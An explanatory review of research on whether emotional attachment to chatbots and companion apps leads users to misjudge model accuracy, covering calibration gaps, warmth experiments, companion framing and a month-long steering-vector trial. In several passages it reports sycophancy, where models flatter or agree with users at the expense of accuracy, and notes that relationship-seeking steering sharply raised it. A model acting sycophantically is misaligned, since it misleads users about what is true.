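# How emotional attachment to language models distorts users' assessment of their abilities

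## Attachment, judged ability and measured ability

Large language models learn from huge quantities of text to write and converse in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika run on them. Some users grow fond of these products, confide in them, and feel a loss when the company changes or withdraws them. Researchers have often studied how such bonds affect loneliness and well-being. A narrower question is whether the bond also leads users to misjudge what the model can do.

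Suppose a user believes that a chatbot gets her tax questions right 90% of the time. An accountant checks a few hundred of the answers and finds that 75% are right, so her estimate is 15 points too high. She also talks to the chatbot most evenings, and she was upset for days when an update changed its tone. Even so, her attachment may not explain any of the 15-point error, because a stranger who read the same answers might also have guessed 90%.

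*Measured ability* is how well a model does on tasks with checkable answers (75% in her case). *Judged ability* is how well a person believes the model does, or will do, on such tasks (90%). The *calibration gap* is judged ability minus measured ability on the same tasks. The tasks must be the same because a chatbot can draft excellent letters but be poor at tax law, and a user who thinks highly of its letters isn't mistaken. The gap is negative when people underestimate the model.

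People's judgments of a model's ability can differ from its measured ability even without attachment. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people exam and trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On the exam questions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time and Google's PaLM 2 50%, and participants generally overestimated the chance that an answer was right. They could also barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers were higher for the right one 75% of the time or slightly more.

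These are old models, and the researchers picked questions to cover every level of model confidence, which probably filled the set with more doubtful answers than an ordinary exam would produce. Some of the overestimate may come from that. Still, forty questions give nobody much time to grow fond of anything. (Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" for a different comparison, between people's confidence and the model's internal confidence.)

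### Attachment and its neighbours

*Attachment* is an emotional bond with a model. Attached users may, for example, turn to the model for comfort or feel distress at losing it. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users of AI companions grieve when an update changes the companion's personality. A person can be attached to a model and still judge its abilities accurately, just as someone can love a grandfather and recognize that he shouldn't drive.

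*Anthropomorphism* is attributing human traits, feelings or a mind to something that is not human. People can do this without being attached to the thing, as when a driver who hates his car says it doesn't feel like starting. The psychologist Nicholas Epley and two colleagues proposed in 2007 that people anthropomorphise more when ideas about humans come readily to mind, when they need to explain or predict a thing's behaviour, and when they lack company. If they are right about company, loneliness could increase both anthropomorphism and attachment, and the two would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

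People also treat machines socially without believing anything odd about them. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. Participants gave more favorable ratings when they answered on the same computer than on a different one, yet denied that they would ever be polite to a machine. Politeness alone can therefore raise a rating of ability. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* applies the same observation to AI companions, and distinguishes between perceived human-likeness, satisfying conversation and out-of-control reliance.

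A *parasocial relationship* is a bond with a figure who does not share it. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described such bonds with broadcast performers in 1956. Their typical case is a viewer who feels she knows a television host who has never heard of her. The term fits chatbots only loosely because a chatbot, unlike the host, replies to the user.

*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. A pharmacist can show it by approving a dose because the software raised no alarm, even if she feels nothing for the software. *Trust* is willingness to rely on something when its mistakes could harm the person relying on it. A tourist can trust a navigation app in an unfamiliar city without being attached to it, and delete it when the trip ends.

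### What it would mean for attachment to distort judgment

A simple equation makes the question exact:

judged ability = *a* + *b* × measured ability + *c* × attachment + error

The constant *a* is a general tendency to rate models high or low. The coefficient *b* is the number of points a judgment rises for each extra point of real ability, and *c* is the number of points it rises for each extra unit of attachment. A perfect judge has *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0. Attachment distorts judgment only if *c* differs from zero with measured ability held fixed.

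The tax user, for example, might score 3 on an attachment scale from 0 to 4. If *a* = 9, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, her judgment is 9 + 75 + 6 = 90, and attachment accounts for 6 of the 15 points by which it exceeds the measured score of 75. If *a* = 15 and *c* = 0, with *b* unchanged, her judgment is also 90, but attachment has no effect on it. Determining which values are right requires data from many people, with differing degrees of attachment, judging the same model on the same tasks.

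Comparing users' attachment with their judgments of ability, without accounting for measured ability, can suggest a distortion where there is none. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and its users average 1 on the attachment scale, while another is right 80% of the time and its users average 3, because people grow attached to a model that works well. If every user judges ability perfectly, judged ability rises by 10 percentage points for each point of attachment, even though *c* is zero. In general, the slope from such a comparison is *c* + *b* × *d*, where *d* is the increase in measured ability per point of attachment.

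Comparing only people who use the same model removes most of that problem, but another remains, because someone who already rates the model highly may grow fond of it for that reason. Traditional theories put trust before attachment. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use* argues for the opposite order with conversational AI, in which the bond forms through friendly exchanges before the user has thought much about reliability, and then raises trust. This could plausibly produce a positive *c*. But the study uses mediation analysis, which splits an association into steps in an order the researcher supplies, so it cannot by itself show that the order is right.

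Robotics researchers share this worry. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a field study with older adults, two participants became and remained highly attached to a robot. The researchers considered them at risk of over-trusting the robot and expecting too much of it. This is a prediction that *c* is above zero, and testing it would require comparing what the two participants expected of the robot with what it could do.

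The cleanest design randomly assigns people to a model that encourages a bond or to one that does not, then measures attachment and judged ability in both groups. This works only if the models don't differ in any other way that affects people's judgment. The obvious thing to vary is *warmth*, the degree to which a model's wording signals friendliness and good intent, but a warmer model may also flatter more or make more mistakes.

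The equation treats fondness as adding a fixed number of points. Fondness might instead make a user slower to notice errors, so that her judgment hardly changes when the model gets worse. This would change *b*, and a study that asks each person for one overall percentage about one model would miss it. A positive *c* also doesn't always make judgment worse. If a sceptic underrates a model by five points and fondness adds five, her estimate becomes correct, even though fondness is not evidence of the model's ability.

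### Other causes of the same gap

Fluent presentation is the best documented alternative to attachment as an explanation for why users misjudge a model's ability. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations in experiments and found that longer ones raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When models are compared, a statistical correction called *style control* estimates how much of a model's rating comes from this kind of presentation.

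Agreeing with the user can also make a model seem more able. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. An answer that repeats what the user already believes looks correct to her. In experiments, flattery has raised people's ratings without a long acquaintance.

Habit can also lead users to overrate a model. A user who has accepted two hundred outputs without checking them has no record of the errors, and can easily mistake this for evidence that the model is reliable. But deferring to a model is not always automation bias. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of them, so deferring was the better policy for participants without expert knowledge.

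Distance from the work also produces a gap between judged and measured ability, even among people who have no feelings about the model. A manager who watches a demonstration and reads a summary sees a selection of outputs, usually the good ones. The people who repair the rest see a different selection, so they arrive at a different estimate of the model's ability.

Several of these causes probably grow with attachment, because a fond user spends more time with the model. If heavier use leads to less checking, an estimate of *c* that holds habit fixed will leave out part of attachment's effect, but one that ignores habit will also include the effect of heavy use unrelated to attachment, such as use at work. Either estimate can be useful, as long as the researcher says which one it is.

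The choice matters in practice because companies use scores or votes from *human raters*, who may be paid or volunteers, to train or rank models. In a *blind comparison*, raters do not know which model wrote which answer. This largely removes the effect of loyalty to a familiar name, but raters can still be swayed by fluency or flattery in the text itself.

### Helpfulness, trust and consciousness are different judgments

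In many studies, chatbot users rate whether the model was helpful, not how often it was right. A person can truthfully call a conversation helpful because it calmed her down or got her started, so judged helpfulness may rise with attachment while judged ability stays the same. Judged ability can also rise without judged helpfulness rising, which limits what one can conclude from the largest trial on the subject, a four-week experiment in which attachment rose and judged helpfulness did not. The result is evidence against the idea that fondness raises every opinion of a model, but it is not a direct measurement of *c*.

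Trust is related to judged ability, but it also depends on the stakes and the alternatives. Someone who cannot reach a doctor may rely on a chatbot that she believes is right only 70% of the time. Belief in a model's consciousness is less closely related to judged ability, since a user may think that a chatbot has feelings and also that it cannot add.

### How common attachment is

The largest body of evidence comes from two linked studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which used ChatGPT data from around the end of 2024. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for affective cues, such as a user seeking support or a model using a pet name. It also collected 4,076 survey replies from ordinary and very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Only a minority in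 either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Heavy users reported slightly more distress at changes in the model's voice or personality.

Emotional cues were very unevenly distributed across users. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users, most almost never triggered a typical classifier, often in less than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) accordingly describes emotional engagement as rare in real-world use. The exact shares should be treated with some caution because the survey reached only people who chose to answer a pop-up on the website, and the classifiers covered only English. But ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, and even 1% of that is more than four million people.

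The second study was a 28-day randomised trial, reported in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day, by text or in one of two voice modes, on personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. Their emotional dependence, a score that covers distress at separation and a felt need for the chatbot, averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. It was higher among people who spent more time with the chatbot and among those who had used companion apps before. The trial is better evidence about ordinary users than about attached ones, because most participants (71.5%) had never used a companion app, and being paid to use a chatbot for five minutes a day is very different from being a devoted Replika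 user.

Together, the two studies also show why correlations are misleading evidence of what makes conversations emotional. On the platform, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations did. When the trial assigned voice or text at random, this difference disappeared, and by some measures text produced more emotional exchanges. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

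Fang and colleagues come closest to *c*. They found that participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study. Everyone used the same underlying model, so differences in ability between models cannot explain this link. But the study measured trust, which is not the same as judged ability. The researchers also did not assign trust or dependence, so either could influence the other, and they present the link as exploratory.

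Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who had used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among those in severe psychological distress, almost half had. These figures don't measure how common attachment is, because they would also count someone who asked once for a breathing exercise. If few users are attached, any effect on judgment will be hard to see in a general survey. For example, if 5% of users are strongly attached and each overrates the model by an extra ten points, the average over all users rises by half a point.

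### Whether the bond is attachment in the psychologist's sense

Attachment has a strict meaning in attachment theory, which John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed by studying infants and their caregivers. A person stays close to the attachment figure, turns to it as a safe haven when distressed, uses it as a secure base from which to explore, and suffers when separated from it. Liking a chatbot or using it every day is not enough to count as attachment in this sense.

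Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied this standard in a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that they examined 12 original studies of robots, scripted chatbots and language-model apps. They concluded that people form personally meaningful connections, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. One of the 12 studies surveyed student users of Replika, of whom 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These students felt supported, but that does not show that they used the chatbot as a secure base or felt distress when separated from it.

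The review is narrative, meaning its authors interpreted the studies without pooling the numbers. They had lost the logs of their original search, rechecked each source afterwards, and do not claim the set is exhaustive. Twelve studies that fail to demonstrate attachment are also weak evidence that it is absent, particularly if few set out to test all four functions.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School takes the opposite view in a working paper of May 2026. According to the HBS AI Institute's summary, *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, he finds evidence of all four markers among users of AI companions. He argues that companions differ from the celebrities in one-way parasocial bonds because they are always available and reply personally. In one study of 14 Replika users, people built the app into their bedtime or lunch routines. In another, Replika users rated their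 relationship with the companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, whereas users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. The first study is very small, and closeness is only part of attachment. The contrast between companion and assistant users is more informative, because it suggests that the two sides are partly describing different users.

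Other assessments fall in between. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) found that chatbot bonds have some features of close human relationships, including mutual influence and frequent, varied conversation. In *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, Petrova (2025) describes a study in which the bond came more from habit and trust than from deep emotion.

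A looser definition of attachment is enough for studying misjudgment. If people who are distressed at losing a model, or who turn to it for comfort, also tend to overestimate its accuracy, it matters little whether the bond meets Bowlby's definition. However, the attachment score must measure only attachment, and instruments vary in how well they do this. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes the AI Attachment Scale, which has 15 items and which its developers tested on 1,259 people in five studies. The scale separates emotional closeness, the replacement of human contact, and moral regard for the AI, none of which is an opinion about accuracy.

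Scales of "AI dependence" are riskier because some of them may mix emotional dependence with functional dependence, meaning reliance on the tool to get things done, as *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review by Dagnino, Fante and Passarelli (2026), refers to the same confusion in its title and calls for clearer constructs and scales made for AI. A programmer who would struggle to finish her work without a model would get a high dependence score on a questionnaire that mixes the two, and she very likely thinks the model is good at programming. Across users like her, dependence scores would correlate with ratings of the model's ability because the two measure nearly the same thing.

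## Whether a friendlier manner makes a model seem abler

People often credit a pleasant colleague with skills that nobody has tested. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which one good quality raises people's opinion of unrelated ones. In the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002, people judge one another mainly on warmth (do they mean well?) and competence (can they do what they set out to do?). If people judge chatbots the same way, a friendly manner could make a chatbot seem more capable long before users become attached to it. The effect of manner is also much easier to test than the effect of attachment, because researchers can set a chatbot's manner with a prompt but can't make users become attached.

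Earlier evidence was mixed. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites work in which warmth affected trust in AI more than competence did, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot.

### Warmth and competence varied separately

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied both qualities at once. Their 115 participants, mostly students, with an average age under 21, talked to a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. Each had 18 exchanges with it on one randomly assigned topic: biology, nineteenth-century US history, healthy living or relationship advice.

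For 58 of the participants, the prompt set the chatbot's warmth and competence each to minimal, medium or maximal, and each person tried all nine combinations. The other 57 tried nine combinations of cognitive empathy (understanding what another person thinks and feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). After every two exchanges, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on each quality, using a single question per quality.

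The table shows how much each rating rose on average from the lowest setting to the highest. A dash means the researchers found no reliable difference.

| Rating | Warmth | Competence | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | 0.40 | 2.97 | 0.80 | – |
| Usefulness | 0.53 | 3.02 | 0.87 | – |
| Trust | 0.60 | 2.31 | 0.50 | – |
| Perceived warmth | 2.83 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 1.31 |
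| Human-likeness | 1.31 | – | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

A warmer manner slightly raised perceived competence even when the prompt held competence fixed. Given the standard error, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7 points. The effect of warmth on trust did not detectably depend on the level of competence set in the prompt.

Competence had about four times as much effect as warmth on trust, nearly six times as much on usefulness and seven times as much on perceived competence. The comparison is reasonably fair because each prompt changed its target quality by nearly the same amount (2.83 points for warmth, 2.97 for competence). The competence prompt also raised perceived warmth by 0.86 points, about twice as much as the warmth prompt raised perceived competence. This fits the worry that people may grow fond of a model because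 they already think it able.

Nearly all of the benefit of warmth came from the step from minimal to medium, which raised trust by 0.54 points. Trust did not reliably rise further. This looks more like a penalty for coldness than a reward for friendliness, so making an already civil chatbot effusive may do little to make it seem more competent.

None of these figures measures a calibration gap, because Kadambi and colleagues never checked whether the answers were right. A chatbot prompted to be incompetent presumably gave worse answers, so participants were right to rate it lower. The warm answers may also have been less accurate than the cold ones, since models retrained for warmth make more mistakes and a prompt might have a similar effect. The trust question ("To what extent do you trust this AI?") also has no units, so someone can move from 4 to 5 on it without changing her estimate of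 how often the chatbot is right.

Another problem is that the prompt linked warmth with "friendliness, trustworthiness, kindness, and sincerity", so some of the rise in trust may come from replies written to sound trustworthy. The prompt also listed confidence as a mark of competence, so some of the "competent" replies may just have sounded more confident. Each participant also encountered all nine versions in one sitting, which makes differences easier to notice than they would be for someone who uses one chatbot.

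The empathy results are more relevant to attachment, because affective empathy is probably the closest of the four qualities to what makes people bond with a companion. It made participants feel closer to the chatbot but did not make it seem more competent, useful or trustworthy. Cognitive empathy raised perceived competence twice as much as warmth did, but participants hardly noticed it as empathy, since their ratings of how well the chatbot took their perspective rose by only 0.31 points. The simplest explanation for the rise in perceived competence is that the prompt produced more relevant answers.

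The choice of topic had a similar effect to affective empathy. In the warmth and competence group, participants who discussed their health or relationships felt closer to the chatbot than those who discussed biology or history (2.51 versus 1.68), but they did not rate its competence, usefulness or trustworthiness reliably higher. With only about thirty people discussing each kind of topic, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

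### The same answers, presented differently

Giving every group the same answers ensures that measured ability is identical across groups. If one group then rates the answers as more accurate than another does, the whole difference is a difference in calibration gap.

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Michelle Cohn and colleagues tested the effects of giving a language model a voice and having it call itself "I". Talking aloud to language models was still new at the time. The researchers had 2,165 US adults put twenty prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a language model but was actually a script. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a computer-generated voice speak them. The opening line was either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

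Participants who heard the voice rated the answers as slightly more accurate, but the topic of the question affected these ratings roughly three times as much. The voice did not change how trustworthy participants found the system overall, or whether they said they would check an answer elsewhere.

The word "I" had no general effect. It raised the rated accuracy of answers about medication and lowered it for answers about careers. The researchers speculate that "I" suggests an expert in the first case and a mere opinion in the second. These two results are uncertain because the published standard errors for accuracy may be too small. The standard error for the voice effect is 0.004 for accuracy but 0.03 for the same participants' ratings of risk, and the other standard errors differ in a similar way. If the larger errors are closer to the truth, the voice effect is still clearly distinguishable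 from chance, but the effects of "I" are only just distinguishable.

A later experiment supports that reading. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, ran similar comparisons with 1,530 US adults aged 18 to 78. The voice again raised perceived accuracy, while "I" again had no overall effect. Participants aged 18 to 26 gave the system lower ratings for accuracy and trust than older people did, which is a reason not to generalise too freely from Kadambi's students, although the voice had a similar effect in every generation.

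Voice is a fairly superficial cue, and so is length, which raised people's confidence in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. People told right answers from wrong ones as well with a short phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" as with a long explanation (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5). They rated the right answer in a pair higher 57% of the time with the phrase and 54% with the explanation.

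Length might account for part of the warmth effect too. Encouragement and follow-up questions make a reply longer, and Kadambi's prompt capped replies at eight sentences but did not make them equally long.

People also rated an answer as much less likely to be right when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and they could better tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, probably because people can doubt an answer without knowing a better one.

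### Humanlike design across countries

A name, a voice or a chatty tone can make a chatbot seem more human without making it seem more capable. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this, in which 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries, chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for at least four minutes about everyday matters such as food.

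The researchers independently varied a chatbot's surface design and its sociability. The more humanlike design had a human name and emoji, an informal tone and pauses of varying length. The more sociable version showed empathy and warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. Participants rated the chatbot 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale when both were high than when both were low, but their ratings of its competence and intelligence did not reliably change.

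Trust did not change overall either. The researchers measured it with a game in which participants chose how much money to entrust to the chatbot, and the amounts were almost identical for the most and least humanlike versions. But Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version with the human name and informal tone but without the added sociability.

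These country results come from exploratory analyses of several outcomes in six countries, and that many comparisons will produce some differences by chance. They cast doubt on a universal rule but don't establish that Brazilians and Japanese react in opposite ways to the same design.

The null result for competence deserves more weight, because the sample was about forty times as large as Kadambi's warmth and competence group. But the two experiments don't flatly contradict each other. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared ratings from different people, each of whom used only one version, and a chat about recipes reveals little about a model's skill. Ratings may also have had little room to rise, since 90% of the 1,100 people in the researchers' first study, which covered ten countries, had already called the same model at least somewhat intelligent. And the less sociable version was factual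 and task-oriented, which is less cold than a chatbot told to show minimal warmth.

People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike trusted it more, even though making it more humanlike had not raised trust on average. The 2024 voice experiment had the same pattern: participants with higher anthropomorphism scores found the system more trustworthy, but adding a voice, which raised those scores, did not raise trustworthiness. That correlation is partly a result of how anthropomorphism was measured, because one of the five questions in the score asked how competent the system was. Such correlations can also arise because some people rate everything generously, or because a conversation that goes well makes a chatbot seem both more human and more reliable. A survey that finds a correlation between anthropomorphism and trust is therefore weak evidence that anthropomorphism causes trust.

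### Presenting a model as a companion

Companies influence users' beliefs through advertising as well as design. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 470 US adults without a computing background either no video or one of three five-minute videos. Each video presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the videos otherwise covered the same topics.

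Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups for both emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) and cognitive ones, such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 against 4.47). The cognitive ratings look like evidence of a halo effect, since they are roughly related to judged ability, but the same people reported trusting the models' outputs less than those who had seen the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). They apparently saw the companion as having more of a mind but considered a tool a safer source of facts.

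Nine months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. They followed Theta's answer 77% of the time after the companion video, 74% after the tool video and 76% with no video. So changing what people believed about the models' minds did not noticeably change how often they followed the advice.

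The machine video did make one difference. People who had seen it followed Theta's self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. Reminding people that a model is a machine may help them read its answers critically, though a difference of five percentage points is not much protection.

Errors could also affect fond and indifferent users differently. *The Decision to Verify* cites research in which people forgave a chatbot's mistakes more readily when it seemed highly human. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, working through Theta's unreliable answers did not reliably change participants' overall ratings of language models' cognitive capacities. When the researchers analyzed each video separately, they found that ratings fell after the task in two groups, by about the same amount for the companion video (from 5.83 to 5.41) as for the tool video (from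 5.33 to 4.79). The companion message did not appear to reduce the effect of the unreliable answers, but the companion group's ratings were higher than the tool group's both before and after the task.

### When affection lowers trust

Some kinds of friendliness make a chatbot seem less reliable. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) found that chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user received lower trust ratings. The study measured something rather different from whether bonds inflate users' judgment, so it isn't direct evidence against that idea.

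The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write both sides of 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot showed one of 13 "companionship behaviours", such as validating the user's feelings or claiming to have emotions. In the United States, 628 people read transcripts and rated the chatbot, and later 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria did the same.

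A "relationship claim" meant that the chatbot spoke as the user's romantic partner, usually while answering an ordinary request. In one transcript, the user asks how the chatbot can be sure that a history book is reliable, and it replies, "I'm always sure when it comes to you!" Readers were less willing to rely on this chatbot for information. They also found it less likeable and, surprisingly, less humanlike.

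Someone who has chosen a romantic companion and talked to it for months would presumably react differently to "my darling". Anthis and colleagues say that their method limits what they can conclude about direct users. The relationship result is therefore about how strangers react to unearned intimacy, and it cannot settle whether an emotional bond distorts a user's judgment.

The milder behaviours are more informative about manner in general. Taken together, the companionship behaviours slightly lowered readers' willingness to rely on the chatbot in both samples. In the US sample, even validating the user's feelings lowered it. Open rudeness also lowered it, by about as much as romance did. Readers seem to have preferred a chatbot that was civil and focused on the task, which is compatible with Kadambi's finding that more warmth stops helping after the medium setting.

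### Intelligence, feeling and the decision to take advice

People can rate a model differently without acting differently, so it matters whether a belief about a model predicts how far people follow it. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, separated two beliefs that are usually grouped together as "anthropomorphism". They asked 410 US adults how far ChatGPT was capable of ten states related to intelligence, such as planning and knowing, and ten related to feeling, such as fear and happiness. On a scale from 1 to 100, participants rated it 59 for intelligence and 12 for feeling on average.

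The same people took a quiz on which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and they could change their own. When the answers differed, they switched 58% of the time.

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent were more likely to take its advice, with roughly three percentage points more switching to its advice for each extra ten points of attributed intelligence. People who attributed more feeling to it switched slightly less. The researchers had expected that belief in ChatGPT's consciousness might also matter, but they found strong evidence that people who held this belief were no more likely to follow the advice.

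The advice actually came from earlier human participants, who were right 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as the people receiving it, so switching gained them nothing on average. The real ChatGPT would very probably have done much better on country populations, so it would be unfair to say that people misjudged it. But they learned little from the advice itself. Those who received more accurate advice neither followed it more nor rated ChatGPT as more intelligent, which is understandable, as nobody told them which answers were right.

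Participants who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more general trust in its advice (a correlation of 0.25), but they switched no more often in the quiz. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that seeing a mind in the model makes people rely on it. Much of the research on attachment uses questionnaires, so its findings about trust may similarly overstate the effect on behaviour.

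Colombatto and colleagues also asked how often participants used social AI apps such as Replika and Character.AI. Frequent users of these apps are the participants most likely to be attached to a chatbot, though the researchers did not measure attachment. They attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT than other participants did, but took its advice less often on a geography quiz. These findings are correlations, and the advice was labelled as ChatGPT's, not as that of a companion they might love. The researchers also suggest that a model's supposed feelings could matter more when someone wants advice about a relationship or their mental health.

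## A month with a relationship-seeking model

Few people can become attached to a chatbot in a few minutes, so short experiments on a chatbot's manner give only limited evidence about the effects of attachment. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some participants got a version that tried to build a relationship with them. It joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. Others got a formal, impersonal version.

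Half of the participants were also randomly assigned to discuss their own health, careers and relationships, while the other half debated UK policy with a chatbot that argued in favour of each proposal. In a separate random split, half had a chatbot with access to summaries of their earlier conversations, and half had one that started afresh every day.

Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 were still taking part on the last day, and the dropout rate did not differ between versions. By comparison, fewer than half of the recruits finished the 28-day ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues.

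### Steering vectors and doses

The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download and modify. For each word or word fragment, every layer of such a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. With the right numbers, this pushes all the model's replies in a chosen direction without changing its instructions.

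To find the right numbers for the vector, Kirk and colleagues had language models write about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Training then adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

The dose is the number the researchers multiply the vector by before adding it. They used five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1), with about 400 participants on each. Participants on dose 0 talked to ordinary Llama. In a separate test with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, and its replies stayed about equally coherent.

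A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can override it. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its style halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

The versions were about equally able, which is the design's most useful feature for studying misjudgment. On most of 12 standard tests, covering areas including knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, scores at every dose in the trial stayed within 2–5% of ordinary Llama's. The exception was sycophancy, which rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, doses slightly beyond those in the trial. Participants with a relationship-seeking version therefore probably got more agreement as well as more friendliness.

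### More attachment, but no more helpfulness

The main comparison is between the two positive doses and the two negative ones. The table shows how much higher the relationship-seeking versions scored, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Participants' answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The model is engaging | +7.4 |
| The model is likeable | +5.4 |
| The model is helpful | +0.2 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over (separation distress) | +6.0 |
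| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| The model is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| AI really is conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |

Participants rated likeability, engagement and helpfulness after every conversation, giving more than 37,000 ratings of each. The 95% interval for the difference in helpfulness is −1.9 to +2.3, and for likeability it is +3.4 to +7.5. These intervals do not overlap, so the two effects differ in size, not just in statistical significance. The helpfulness difference did not reliably change over the month. The researchers report that their results held when they compared only the two moderate doses or only the two extreme ones.

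People who spent a month with a chatbot they liked more, missed more and saw more as a friend did not think it more useful. This is strong evidence that fondness for a model does not affect every opinion people have of it.

The extra sycophancy makes the result more surprising. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 US participants. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. All three versions had the same instructions on tone. Throughout the trial, participants found conversations with the agreeable version more helpful.

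Kirk's result may combine two opposite effects. Agreement may have made the relationship-seeking versions seem more helpful, while jokes and talk about the chatbot's supposed life took up space that advice could have filled. If so, an equally warm model that joked and talked about itself less would have scored higher. The trial cannot test this because the steering vector changed all these behaviors together.

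The agreeable chatbot's higher ratings may reflect comfort more than a belief that its advice was better. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants said it gave them more emotional support and validation than the neutral chatbot did, but not more practical advice or new perspectives.

A smaller study also gives some evidence against Kirk's result. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared versions of a chatbot that coached people to exercise over six weeks. Participants tended to trust the empathetic version more and find it more useful. But the pattern was inconsistent and 18 people did not complete the six weeks, so the study can't outweigh Kirk's trial of two thousand people.

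### How much distortion the trial leaves possible

The trial rules out a large average effect on helpfulness but not a small one. The upper end of the interval is a rise of 2.3 points, about two-fifths of the rise in likeability.

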